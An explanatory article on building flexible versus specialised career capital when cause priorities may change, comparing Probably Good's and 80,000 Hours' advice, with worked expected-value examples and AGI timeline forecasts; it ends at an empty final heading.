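# Building career capital that stays useful if your cause priorities change

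## Career capital and the two organisations that advise on it

Career capital is the skills, credentials, connections and savings that increase what a person can achieve later in a career. A graduate may think that AI safety (keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm) is probably the most pressing problem to work on, but think otherwise in five years. Specialising in AI safety at once would give the graduate knowledge and contacts that are worth most in that field. The graduate could instead build career capital through some years of training and work that employers in many fields value, but would then start late if AI safety turned out to be the right choice after all.

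Two nonprofits, Probably Good and 80,000 Hours, advise people who face this choice and want their work to do as much good as possible. Probably Good covers many problems, and for people who are unsure it leans towards career capital that is useful in many fields. 80,000 Hours concentrates on advanced AI and puts more weight on getting into AI work soon.

### What career capital consists of

In *Career capital*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, the organisation's founder Benjamin Todd credits the term to the careers book *So Good They Can't Ignore You*. The academics DeFillippi and Arthur had described three types of career capital earlier, in 1994, according to an LSE article on job transitions.

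Probably Good's account has four components, which appear in *Career Capital* (2024), a Christians for Impact article that draws heavily on Probably Good's own. Skills are specific abilities, such as knowing a programming language. Credentials are evidence of ability that an outsider can check, such as a degree or, in Todd's example, code that a programmer has put online. Connections are the relationships through which people hear about jobs and find collaborators. As an undergraduate, Todd went to many talks outside his course and in 2009 met the philosopher Toby Ord, which he says shaped his whole career. Savings let a person take a path that pays little or might fail, such as starting an organisation.

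80,000 Hours calls this last component "runway" and measures it by how long a person could live comfortably with no income, so both saving money and cutting expenses lengthen it. An earlier edition of the chapter, *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, recommended at least six months of runway for financial security and 12 to 18 months for a major career change. Someone who expects to rethink their choice of problem has a particular reason to aim for 12 to 18 months.

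80,000 Hours adds character to these four, meaning traits such as integrity, humility and good judgement. It argues that other people's trust depends on these traits, and that colleagues and incentives shape them. So a graduate with two offers might turn down the firm whose bonuses reward misleading customers.

*Should young EAs really focus on career capital*, a critique addressed to followers of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), compares a career to climbing a cherry tree, where each branch leads to some further branches and rules out others. On this view, the jobs that a skill or contact leads to matter as well as how much career capital a person has. Both organisations allow for this by separating flexible career capital, which is useful across many causes and kinds of job, from specialised career capital, such as expertise in synthetic biology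 for preventing pandemics, which is worth most in one cause or path. 80,000 Hours calls the flexible kind "transferable".

### Why it matters most early on

Both accounts give the same two reasons for building career capital early. Beginners have decades left to use it, and they give up little by building it first, because few people achieve much in their first jobs.

The evidence on the first point comes mostly from earnings and records of creative work. Average US earnings rise by about 127 per cent between the ages of 25 and 55, according to a study that 80,000 Hours cites, and peak at around 50. In US government surveys, earnings grow fastest early on, by 6.5 per cent a year between 18 and 24, 3.3 per cent between 25 and 34, and close to zero after 45. Researchers and artists tend to peak between 30 and 60, with pure mathematicians near the bottom of that range and historians and philosophers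 nearer 50.

A rough calculation shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose a year of training replaces a year of ordinary work and makes someone 10 per cent more productive for the rest of their career. They then make up the lost output after ten years of work. A 22-year-old with 40 years ahead loses one year's output and gains the equivalent of 3.9 years' output (39 × 0.1), while a 57-year-old who will retire at 65 never makes up the loss. If the beginner would have produced only half as much as an experienced worker during the year of training, they lose half a year's output and make it up in five years. The calculation assumes that a year's work is worth the same whenever it happens, which people who expect powerful AI soon dispute.

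Todd uses Kate as an example of the risk of skipping this stage. She joined a nonprofit straight out of university and soon stopped advancing. She went back to the corporate world for several years and believes she would have ended up further ahead if she had started there.

The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because earnings only loosely track the good a person does. They also show that people improve with years of work, but not that a detour into training or a corporate job beats starting on the problem itself, since people learn in directly useful jobs too. 80,000 Hours makes much the same point. Todd compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at the consultancy Deloitte followed by a move to a nonprofit, and advises the second only if it leads to a significantly more senior post, because otherwise the person has given up two years of useful work for nothing.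 The chapter counts both waiting too long and failing to invest in oneself as mistakes.

### What can change a person's priorities

A cause area is a broad problem that a person can work on, such as AI safety, global health or animal welfare. A person's cause priorities are their ranking of cause areas by how much good their own work could do in each. The ranking depends on facts about the world, moral views and the person, so a change in any of these can reorder it.

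New evidence is the most familiar reason priorities change. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* describes Bilal Chughtai, who left a cosmology PhD after one week. Living through COVID-19 had shown him how urgent some other problems were, and he doubted that he wanted to be an academic cosmologist. He took a programming job, studied machine learning in his spare time, and after a series of fellowships joined Google DeepMind to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

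For the graduate at the start of this section, the evidence most likely to change is about AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) or AI that automates AI research will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. According to the notes to the 80,000 Hours Podcast's *We're updating our career advice for the strangest time in history* (2026), some leading AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of AI beginning to automate AI research that year, and a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. Someone who put AI safety first because of forecasts like these would have reason to reconsider that choice if the forecasts changed a lot.

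Extra work in a field can also achieve less as more people and money enter it. 80,000 Hours observes that donors and charities have gradually taken the best opportunities in global health, and the cost of saving a life has risen. It expects a year of work in 2050 to achieve less than a year of work in 2030. The same probably holds for climate change, where early support for the solar industry did far more than extra money for solar panels does today. 80,000 Hours judges the decline to be fairly slow in both fields. It could be much faster in a small field if a large funder arrived.

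Moral views change too, sometimes without any new facts. Someone who comes to give animal suffering more weight will give factory farming higher priority. Someone who becomes a longtermist, believing that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, will tend to give higher priority to risks that could end human civilisation. Probably Good planned for such shifts from the beginning. Its founders wrote that people attached to one cause, or focused on near-term problems, might reconsider their views over time if they first found career advice that took those views seriously.

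The last common reason is poor personal fit, meaning that a person is likely to do worse in a job than others who might take it. Koehler (2020) argued in *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities* that even the most pressing issue might not be the best one for many people to work on, because talents, experience and temperaments differ. Lauren Kuhns, another of Todd's examples, went on from a psychology master's to a PhD despite her doubts. She disliked it, left academia as soon as she finished, and found that the doctorate did little to help her get the jobs she wanted.

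Poor fit does more damage to career capital than the other three. A researcher who leaves AI safety because they dislike research may have no use for their research skills anywhere, whereas one who leaves because the evidence has changed can take those skills to another cause.

Experienced people face the question as well as graduates. *Ajeya's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that some generalists working on AI safety and policy should probably switch to biosecurity. The suggestion was for people good at operations, analysis and writing, which are skills both fields can use.

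### 80,000 Hours and Probably Good

80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years, as Todd explains in *Why read this guide?*. It publishes a career guide and a podcast, runs a job board, advises people one to one and helps organisations find staff. The Hoover Institution credits it with helping more than 3,000 people find careers that tackle pressing problems. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reported 50 staff. In 2025 it turned its focus to AGI.

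80,000 Hours had aimed its work at only some of its readers well before that. In *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, Todd (2020) listed groups the organisation could not serve, so that others could help them. The groups included people drawn to global health or factory farming, people over 35 or under 20, and those who wanted advice specific to countries outside the English-speaking world. More than half of the organisation's effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter one of its priority paths. It could also give personal advice to only about a fifth of those who applied.

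This was almost certainly the post that prompted Probably Good. The brothers Omer and Sella Nevo had given career advice locally for several years, and contacted 80,000 Hours after it described the gaps it saw. They announced Probably Good in November 2020 as a more general careers organisation. The name is deliberately modest. "Good" refers both to the quality of the advice and to its moral aim, and "probably" applies to each. When commenters objected that the name suggested a lack of ambition, the reply was that too much trust in the advice was a bigger worry.

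Probably Good's founders called their neutrality between causes "agnosticism". When a recommendation depends on an unresolved philosophical or factual question, Probably Good said it would point out which assumptions make a path promising and leave the judgement to the reader. This neutrality does not extend to questions that good evidence has settled or to views on which the relevant experts agree, and the founders did not think that every choice does equal good. In its planning document, Probably Good argued that because of moral uncertainty (not knowing which moral view is correct), supporting work in several causes could plausibly be very important. The founders also hoped that some people who began with an easier career change would later move to a higher-impact one.

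Probably Good now offers online guides, a job board, a newsletter and one-to-one advising. Its *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) reports more than 500 advising calls and at least 85 people helped into impactful careers over roughly a year and a half. The organisation had also tried headhunting and workshops, but paused both to concentrate on advising. It is hard to know how many of the 85 would have made the move anyway. Probably Good estimates this partly by asking them, and describes the method as very much a work in progress.

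People have asked Probably Good several times how it differs from 80,000 Hours, and its answers have been fairly consistent. In 2023 it named different causes, a broader audience and, as the most significant difference in approach, being "a lot more uncertain about things", which affects what it recommends and which paths it will consider. A year later it said that the two organisations share a goal and differ mostly in emphasis. It said it gives relatively more weight to moral and factual uncertainty, and so offers information and decision-making tools more than final conclusions. It also said that it supports the causes committed longtermists care about, but tends to direct them to 80,000 Hours, which has specialised in those causes.

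After 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI, Probably Good saw more room for its own approach, and wrote in a comment on its *New guides on how to (actually) get a job* (2025) that there was an even greater need for "principles-first" guidance. Neither organisation treats the other as a rival, however. 80,000 Hours' *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space* describes Probably Good as similar in mission and style, and compares leaving career advice to one or two organisations with closing Harvard's physics research because MIT already does physics.

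Probably Good set out to serve people who are undecided, and it refers committed longtermists elsewhere. A graduate who thinks AI safety is probably the top priority falls between these two groups. When Probably Good relaunched its advising in 2025, someone asked whether to go to it, to 80,000 Hours or to both, and it recommended applying to both.

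## When flexible career capital is worth more than specialised

Probably Good's advice on career capital, as adapted by Christians for Impact, depends on how sure a person is of their direction. Flexible career capital "may be a safer bet" for someone who does not know which cause or kind of job to aim for, while someone confident in a chosen path can gain a significant advantage there by specialising.

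The adaptation's examples of flexible capital are a degree from a prestigious university, experience at a well-known company, and training in a field that is in demand across many sectors, such as mathematics. Mathematics is directly useful in many jobs, while a famous employer's name is more useful as evidence of ability. According to *Liquidity in careers and skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, other employers know how large firms screen applicants and have seen many of their former staff, so they can estimate how good the next one is likely to be.

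Probably Good published similar advice in 2023, when its staff wrote advice to their younger selves. One staff member recommended prioritising broadly applicable skills such as learning and communication, especially for people unsure what they will do later, because time spent mastering a highly specialised skill is wasted if they never use it again. The same person saw nothing wrong with learning specialised skills when a task calls for them. Learning R, a programming language for statistics, also makes someone a better programmer in general. Most jobs build both kinds of capital, so the choice is usually how much of each to build.

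None of this assumes that AI will advance slowly. Probably Good has written that AI systems matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade".

### The argument for flexibility

The argument for flexible career capital has four premises: a person's cause priorities may well change, specialised capital loses much of its value when they do, flexible capital loses less, and the expected loss is greater than what the person would have gained by specialising.

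80,000 Hours once argued more strongly than Probably Good does now that priorities change. In an early post, *How important is keeping your options open?*, it asked readers to imagine retiring after a 50-year career that began when nuclear war was the big issue and neither AIDS nor climate change was considered a huge problem. It also asked several people involved in priorities research how much more effective the top recommendation of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would be in two years. They answered 50 to 300 per cent. On those figures, a person unable to switch would lose 30 to 70 per cent of their annual impact after two years. Over ten years, someone able to switch would achieve six times as much as someone who could not, which is roughly the result if the best option doubles in value every two years.

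Those forecasts are poor evidence today. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Why and how to keep your options open* that the people it polled were probably biased, and the forecast conflicts with its current view that the best opportunities in global health are running out. Changes in career advice are better evidence. The early post counted the flexibility of donations as a reason for earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary). In 2019, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote in *The career and the community* that earning to give had turned out less useful than most people thought, and that politics had become a recommended path only in the past few years. Someone who followed the best advice available when they graduated could have had good reason to reconsider before they were 30.

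How much value specialised capital loses when you change causes depends on what it consists of. In *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity*, a programmer describes leaving web advertising for a small nonprofit that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics. The programmer knew the advertising business very well and was becoming an expert in international privacy law. In the new job, the programmer spends the week coding and analysing data, and has to learn about diseases and genetic sequencing on the job. The coding skills kept their value, but the advertising expertise probably lost most of its.

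Some skills that look specialised are wanted by many employers. In 2023, 80,000 Hours used knowledge of malaria and of information security as its two examples of specialised capital, but the same chapter recommended information security partly because high demand and good salaries provide "great backup options". Knowledge of malaria has far fewer uses outside global health. Ngo also suggests that experience of leading one team mostly carries over to leading another, and that a PhD matters more for teaching someone to do good research in their field than for expertise on one topic. If so, the case for flexible capital is weaker, because people who specialise and then leave keep more of what they built. However, Ngo labels this an assumption and offers little evidence for it.

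Flexible career capital loses less value when your priorities change, almost by definition, but it can still be worth less than specialised capital. Adekoya, Tan and Michael B point out that the most general option is probably not the best one for any specific path.

Flexible capital helps people move into AI safety as well as out of it. A statistician working on global health who decides in 2028 that AI safety matters more can still use their statistical skills, but would have little use for detailed knowledge of how to distribute malaria nets. A graduate who is unsure about AI safety may therefore want flexible capital even if they start in another cause.

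People can switch causes quickly even without an obviously flexible background. According to 80,000 Hours, Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years when she decided to work on preventing pandemics. She joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy, and in under two years was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19. This is a single success story chosen for a career guide, so it doesn't show how often such moves fail, but it is evidence against assuming that a specialised start closes off other causes.

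### A worked example

Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how likely the person is to stay. Suppose specialised capital is worth 10 to someone who stays in their cause and 2 to someone who leaves, while flexible capital is worth 6 either way. Suppose also that some specialised paths come with a backup option, a specific job or path the person could take if the preferred one fails or stops seeming worthwhile, and that having one raises the 2 to 5.

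| Career capital | Value if the person stays | Value if the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, no backup option | 10 | 2 |
| Specialised, with a backup option | 10 | 5 |
| Flexible | 6 | 6 |

If *p* is the chance of staying in AI safety, specialising without a backup is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average. That exceeds the 6 from flexible capital when *p* is above (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 50 per cent. With the backup, the threshold falls to (6 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 20 per cent. A graduate who puts the chance of staying at 40 per cent should therefore prefer flexible capital if there is no backup (5.2 against 6), and should specialise if there is one (7 against 6).

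An estimate of someone's chance of staying in a cause has to include their chance of finding work in it. A graduate might be 70 per cent sure of still ranking AI safety first in five years but have only an even chance of getting a job in it. Their chance of staying is then 35 per cent, which is too low to justify specialising without a backup.

The thresholds also depend on how much flexible capital is worth. If the best jobs in the cause require experience that a generalist lacks, flexible capital might be worth only 4 to someone who stays and still 6 to someone who leaves. Specialising is then better if the chance of staying is above 40 per cent without a backup, or above about 14 per cent with one. If flexible capital is instead worth 8 either way, the thresholds are 75 and 60 per cent, and the backup makes much less difference.

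All these values are invented. Adekoya and colleagues doubt that anyone can define a unit of career capital, because any mix of skills and contacts leads to some jobs and not others. Without real numbers, a person can still ask how much worse off than a generalist they would be if they had to leave.

An older calculation by 80,000 Hours gives flexibility a much larger advantage. It compares two people who each start out producing one unit of impact every five years. The first stays put, while the second moves after five years to an option twice as good. Over 40 years, the first produces 8 units and the second 15. If the second person could move to an option twice as good every five years, they would produce 255. But the calculation assumes that flexibility has no downside and that the first person never moves. If specialising nearly doubled the first person's output from the start, they would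 produce 15 units without moving.

### Why 80,000 Hours changed its emphasis

In its 2017 career guide, 80,000 Hours told readers to focus primarily on transferable career capital and suggested getting it through jobs such as consulting. It dropped that emphasis in 2023. *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) explains that 80,000 Hours had come to think the old advice might lead people to neglect experience, such as working in an AI lab or studying synthetic biology, that is very useful for getting into the most impactful jobs. The new advice was to "get good at something useful", which meant choosing valuable skills that suit you, finding work that lets you practise them, and having concrete backup plans instead of relying on general transferability.

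In the worked example's terms, 80,000 Hours came to believe that generalists lose more than it had thought when they aim for the best jobs, and that a named backup option offers protection with less sacrifice. Both changes lower the threshold for specialising. The objection is serious for anyone whose preferred jobs require experience in the field, but weaker for someone aiming at operations or communications roles, where many causes need much the same skills.

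The change was smaller than it sounds, however, because 80,000 Hours still held that more transferability is better, all else equal. In its 2023 chapter on career capital, it advised people to lean towards transferable capital early on and whenever they were more uncertain about their long-term role. But it also said that the most impactful jobs often require specialist capital, so most people should probably focus on that at some point. This is close to Probably Good's conditional advice.

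An example 80,000 Hours uses to argue for direct routes also supports starting with a flexible skill. Daniel Ziegler could already code when he left college and wanted to do technical research on AI safety. He asked Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, how best to enter the field. He and a housemate then spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error, reading 20 to 30 key papers and practising the main algorithms. That was enough to get him a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours estimates that he saved at least several years compared with more roundabout routes. But the specialised study took only six weeks because he already had a flexible skill, coding. When people can add specialised knowledge that quickly, they lose little by delaying it.

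### Exploring before choosing

80,000 Hours has criticised the idea of keeping your options open since at least its 2023 guide, and explains why more fully in the 2026 chapter *How to make your career plan*. It argues that keeping options open in practice usually means taking a generically prestigious job and hoping to work out what to do later, and that the job becomes an excuse not to think hard about that question. People then build middling career capital when they could have advanced faster towards something better, and they tend to stay in the job too long.

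It recommends deciding which of three stages you are in and pursuing that stage's priority ambitiously:

- **Explore.** People who are deeply unsure should learn about promising long-term paths and test them until they are ready to bet on one for a few years. This is most common between 18 and 24, though an older person changing direction might spend a year or two on it. A reasonable guess is enough to move on.
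- **Build.** People with some idea of their direction should gain the career capital that advances them fastest along it, ideally with backup options. This is most common between 24 and 34.
- **Deploy.** People then use what they have built to work on pressing problems. Most who do this are 34 or older, but someone younger might start early if they find an unusually good opportunity or think that time is short.

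80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who have thought about their plans, remain extremely uncertain and cannot explore further. It advises them to build the best transferable career capital they can. This means committing to something that builds excellent skills, connections and credentials, which 80,000 Hours distinguishes from keeping options open. For example, it might mean joining a startup instead of Deloitte.

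Probably Good recommends flexible capital to people who are unsure, whereas 80,000 Hours recommends that they first try to become more certain. The worked example shows why exploring can be valuable. At a 50 per cent chance of staying, specialising without a backup and building flexible capital are both worth 6. If the person could find out in advance whether they would stay, they would specialise if they were staying and build flexible capital if they weren't, for an average of 8. A perfect test would therefore be worth taking if it reduced that average by less than 2.

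Flexible career capital is a better answer to doubts about causes than to doubts about personal fit, which people can often resolve by trying the work. An internship won't settle when AGI will arrive or how much animal suffering matters. Although such trials are far from perfect, a graduate can learn a good deal about whether they like research from three months on a research project.

### Choosing a backup that survives a change of cause

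For people who do commit to a path, 80,000 Hours recommends an A/B/Z plan, an idea from Reid Hoffman's careers book *The Startup of You*. Plan A is the person's best guess at how to get where they want to end up. Plan B is a set of nearby alternatives. Plan Z is a temporary fallback that pays the bills if both fail, such as living off savings or going back to an old job.

80,000 Hours describes the career plan of Megan Cansfield, who had majored in Chinese studies and was studying in Beijing when she decided to work on risks at the intersection of AI and great power conflict. Her Plan A was to work her way up through the US government, become an expert in multilateral relations and advise on international agreements about AI. Her Plan B was to work at a strategic consultancy focused on China or Asia, or in another national security or public sector job. Her Plan Z was to return to corporate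 investigations, a field that tends to do well in recessions. Her first step was a job analysing Chinese social media for the US Embassy in Beijing, and in 2025 she won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank.

Cansfield's Plan B would have stayed useful after a change of mind about AI, because governments and firms want people who understand China for many other reasons. But many Plan Bs depend on the same cause as Plan A. If a researcher's Plan A is a job at one AI safety organisation and their Plan B is a similar job at another, the backup helps if they are rejected, but not if they decide that AI safety is no longer the top priority. Anyone who specialises but thinks their priorities might change needs at least one backup outside the cause.

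80,000 Hours also suggests reviewing the plan every 6 to 24 months, or whenever important information is due. An aspiring academic could decide in advance to reconsider if they have not published a set number of papers by a set date. Someone working on a cause could likewise write down now what evidence would make them leave it.

### Whether people overrate safe options

80,000 Hours is also sceptical of flexibility because people may choose it for bad reasons. An older post, *Are our most engaged readers overweighting career capital?*, compared a safe project, such as a job at a prestigious firm, with an interesting one that has a small chance of exceptional success. People dislike unpredictable results and risk, and feel uncomfortable doing something unusual, which pushes them towards the safe project even when the other is better. Overconfidence pushes the other way, but 80,000 Hours guessed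 that most people lean too far towards safety. According to *Liquidity in careers and skills*, part of what people get from easily recognised career paths is psychological comfort, which does nothing for anyone they hope to help.

The post also argued that impact varies more than career capital. One serious option rarely offers more than twice the career capital of another, but it can have ten times the immediate impact, so immediate impact should often decide the choice. This is less convincing for people starting their careers. If they achieve little in their first jobs, achieving ten times as much may still be worth less than doubling what they can do over the following 30 years.

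In a post defending broad career capital, Ngo describes social pressure within effective altruism to work at the movement's own organisations. Jobs there carry high status, the people who give advice and money often work there, and each organisation wants as many applicants as possible. Ngo thinks these pressures lead new graduates to specialise too soon, and that most should spend their first few years or longer building career capital, often outside the movement. Ngo's "very uninformed" guess is that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer. After some years elsewhere, the same person might be more than ten times as valuable in direct work, though Ngo is very uncertain about that too.

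Ngo gives the example of senior executives at the World Bank, who can influence the priorities of whole governments. It wouldn't be sensible to tell a student to gamble a career on becoming one, but after a couple of years on that track their chances should be much clearer. Ngo concedes that people often overrate credentials, that many keep accumulating career capital without ever using it, and that some graduates should go straight into the movement's organisations because they fit the work very well and learn fast. Which way a graduate is biased probably depends on whom they know. If most of their friends work in AI safety, Ngo's warning is more relevant than these concessions.

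Ngo worries about value drift, as do Adekoya and colleagues. People who take a job elsewhere to build career capital may lose interest in their original aim and never come back. If one in five people who take the flexible route drift away entirely, its average value in the worked example falls from 6 to 4.8, and the threshold for specialising without a backup drops from 50 to 35 per cent. Adekoya and colleagues suggest staying involved through events, contacts and side projects to reduce the risk.

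## How short AI timelines change the advice

Career capital is only useful if there is time to use it. If governments and AI companies make their most important decisions about AGI before 2030, a graduate who starts a five-year PhD in 2026 will finish too late to affect them. The same graduate could spend a decade becoming influential first if those decisions come in 2045. 80,000 Hours takes short timelines seriously enough to have reorganised its work around them.

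### The 2025 shift to AGI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well (*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was mainly in how its staff spent their time. They would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and would set a higher bar for including jobs in other causes on the job board. Older articles on those causes would stay online.

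80,000 Hours gave three reasons for the decision. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, which most of its staff would not have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people still had a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place, and that it could help more people take that chance. It described the decision as a bet that might not pay off.

80,000 Hours' new focus is broader than technical research. Staff judge work by how much it would help AI go better, not by how closely it relates to AI, so advice on preventing pandemics still counts where AI makes them more likely. The organisation also still thinks that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

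### How soon AGI might arrive

*Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, a primer by Todd for 80,000 Hours, gives advice for individuals. It is undated but cites benchmark results from the end of 2024 and makes the same case as an article Todd published in March 2025. Todd saw a good chance that by 2028 AI agents would surpass humans at coding and reasoning and complete projects lasting several weeks. He expected growth in computing power and research staff to run into limits around 2028–32, so either AGI would arrive within about five years or progress would slow significantly.

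Some of Todd's forecasts from that period were too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares them with what happened. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

Forecasters still disagree about when AGI will arrive, despite faster progress on tests. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records, gave a median date of 2050 in a survey published in June. LEAP uses a strict definition, under which AI must outperform the top 10 per cent of experts on 90 per cent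 of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Todd's review also found that AI progressed faster than the typical forecaster expected on most of the LEAP questions he checked, which is a reason to discount the panel's date somewhat.

Forecasts for AI that automates AI research, which could come before AGI, are mostly earlier than those for AGI. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin said that his timelines had shortened by about a year and that fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 60 per cent chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The forecast assumes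 that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Wiblin also gave four reasons why AGI could still be a long way off:

- Nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help.
- Current models may lack some crucial ability, such as original insight or learning from few examples.
- Training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, may not help much with messy ones, such as running a business.
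- A shortage of computing power may hold research back even after AI does all the work of the researchers.

The second reason is weaker now than it was in July, at least for original insight, because AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems by October.

80,000 Hours now expects AGI later than it did at the time of the shift. Until January 2026, its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI within the next decade. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030–35 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50 per cent chance.

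The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should plan for the whole range of dates when AI might transform the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent chance that such AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He sees about a one in five chance of it arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have any influence keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, as a PhD or major career change might, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

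### What 80,000 Hours advises individuals to do

80,000 Hours gives different advice to people with and without work experience. It says people with some experience, roughly those aged 25 and over, should usually spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then apply for jobs. If nobody hires them, it recommends asking people in the field what would best prepare them over the next 3 to 12 months, then doing that.

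People at the start of their careers should often apply for jobs and fellowships too, especially if they have technical skills. But in most cases, 80,000 Hours expects them to need to spend at least one to three years building skills first. It chose the skills it recommends partly because they make people more employable in general. People under 24 should typically put more weight on career capital, people over 30 should put more on using the skills they have, and those in between could prioritize either.

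This advice is less hurried than one might expect from an organisation that thinks AGI could come within five years. Todd thinks the best opportunities will probably continue for 1 to 10 years after AGI arrives, while AI transforms research and the economy, which makes 4 to 15 years in total. He therefore considers a year spent becoming 30 per cent more productive or influential than one would otherwise have been "probably a good deal". He would also rather see someone excel at something for two years than be mediocre at AI work for four, because excelling leads to better opportunities.

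Everyone should also have a backup plan, or choose steps that leave them in a reasonable position if AGI takes much longer or never comes. Todd repeated this kind of advice in May 2026, suggesting that people who apply for AI jobs and get no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill at a startup, in government or even in a different cause.

Jess Whittlestone's career followed a similar route. She studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, then moved into AI ethics and policy. She later led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her work outside AI evidently did not keep her out of the field, but she moved when fewer people were competing for such jobs.

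### Todd's three scenarios

Todd gave a fuller argument about timing in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded on 7 May 2026, in which he described three scenarios. In the short one, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows in about 2028–30. In the medium one, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the long one, current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

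Some people argue for acting as if AGI were certain to come soon. They reason that the world would be least prepared in that case and few people would be working on the risks, so each person's work would count for more. If they turned out to be wrong, they could still find something else to do.

Todd, however, told 80,000 Hours that most people would be better able to help in the medium scenario. A student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Todd said that people who moved into AI around 2015 or 2016 are now often senior in nonprofits, safety teams and governments.

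Todd combines the two views by weighing a person's ability to help against the leverage of AI work, meaning how much difference a given amount of work makes. Ability rises with experience, while leverage falls as more people enter the field. The best year to aim for is the one when ability multiplied by leverage is highest, though Todd describes it as the point where the two curves cross. If a person's ability grows by 30 per cent a year while leverage falls by 20 per cent, their potential impact rises by 4 per cent a year (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Once their ability is growing by only 10 per cent a year, their potential impact falls by 12 per cent a year.

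New graduates usually improve quickly and have their best year later, so Todd steers them towards the medium scenario. An experienced official or researcher has less room to improve and can concentrate on the short scenario. Todd sees a case for much more urgency than ten years ago, but he doesn't think most people should plan as if only the next three years matter.

### A worked example of timing

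Suppose people have another 3 years (40 per cent likely), 8 years (40 per cent) or 20 years (20 per cent) to influence how AGI turns out. A graduate can start work now and produce 1 unit of impact a year, or train for two years first. After training, they produce 3 units a year if it goes very well, or 1.2 if it adds little.

| Choice | 3 years | 8 years | 20 years | Expected impact | With the 3-year case weighted fivefold |
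|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 3 | 8 | 20 | 8.4 | 13.2 |
| Train, then produce 3 a year | 3 | 18 | 54 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Train, then produce 1.2 a year | 1.2 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

Two years of training are clearly worth it if they triple the graduate's output. Even if only three years remain, the graduate produces as much as by starting now, because one year at 3 units equals three years at 1 unit. Training that adds only 20 per cent is worse than starting now. The break-even gain is about 31 per cent, or 65 per cent if the three-year case counts five times as much.

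Todd's 30 per cent rule applies to a single year of training, and the example supports it. A year that raises output to 1.3 gives an expected 9.6 units, compared with 8.4 for starting now. However, the rule fails if the time left is certain to be less than about four years and four months, because the graduate would not have time to make up the lost year.

The fivefold weight represents the view that work matters much more if AGI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to doubt so large a weight. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more when automated AI research arrives in 2035 than when it arrives in 2027. It also expects a greater risk of a few people seizing extreme power in the earlier case. On those figures, a fivefold weight is justified only if each unit of work reduces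 the risk of AI takeover 6.5 to 7.5 times as much in the short scenario as in the medium one.

Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately should prioritise short timelines. Few new graduates fit that description. For work on improving the future if humanity avoids a takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, Forethought favours prioritising timelines of ten years or more. The estimates are rough, and Forethought says that making them on a different day could have reversed the ranking.

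The example leaves out learning on the job, and such learning favours starting now. If the graduate who starts now produces 1 unit a year for two years and then improves to 2 units a year, their expected impact rises from 8.4 to 14.8. If they improve to about 2.7 units a year, they match the graduate whose training tripled their output. Todd's rule allows for this by comparing training with what the person would otherwise have done. So a master's degree should count as a 30 per cent gain only if it adds that much beyond what a year in a job would have taught.

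### Whether five years in AI would set someone back

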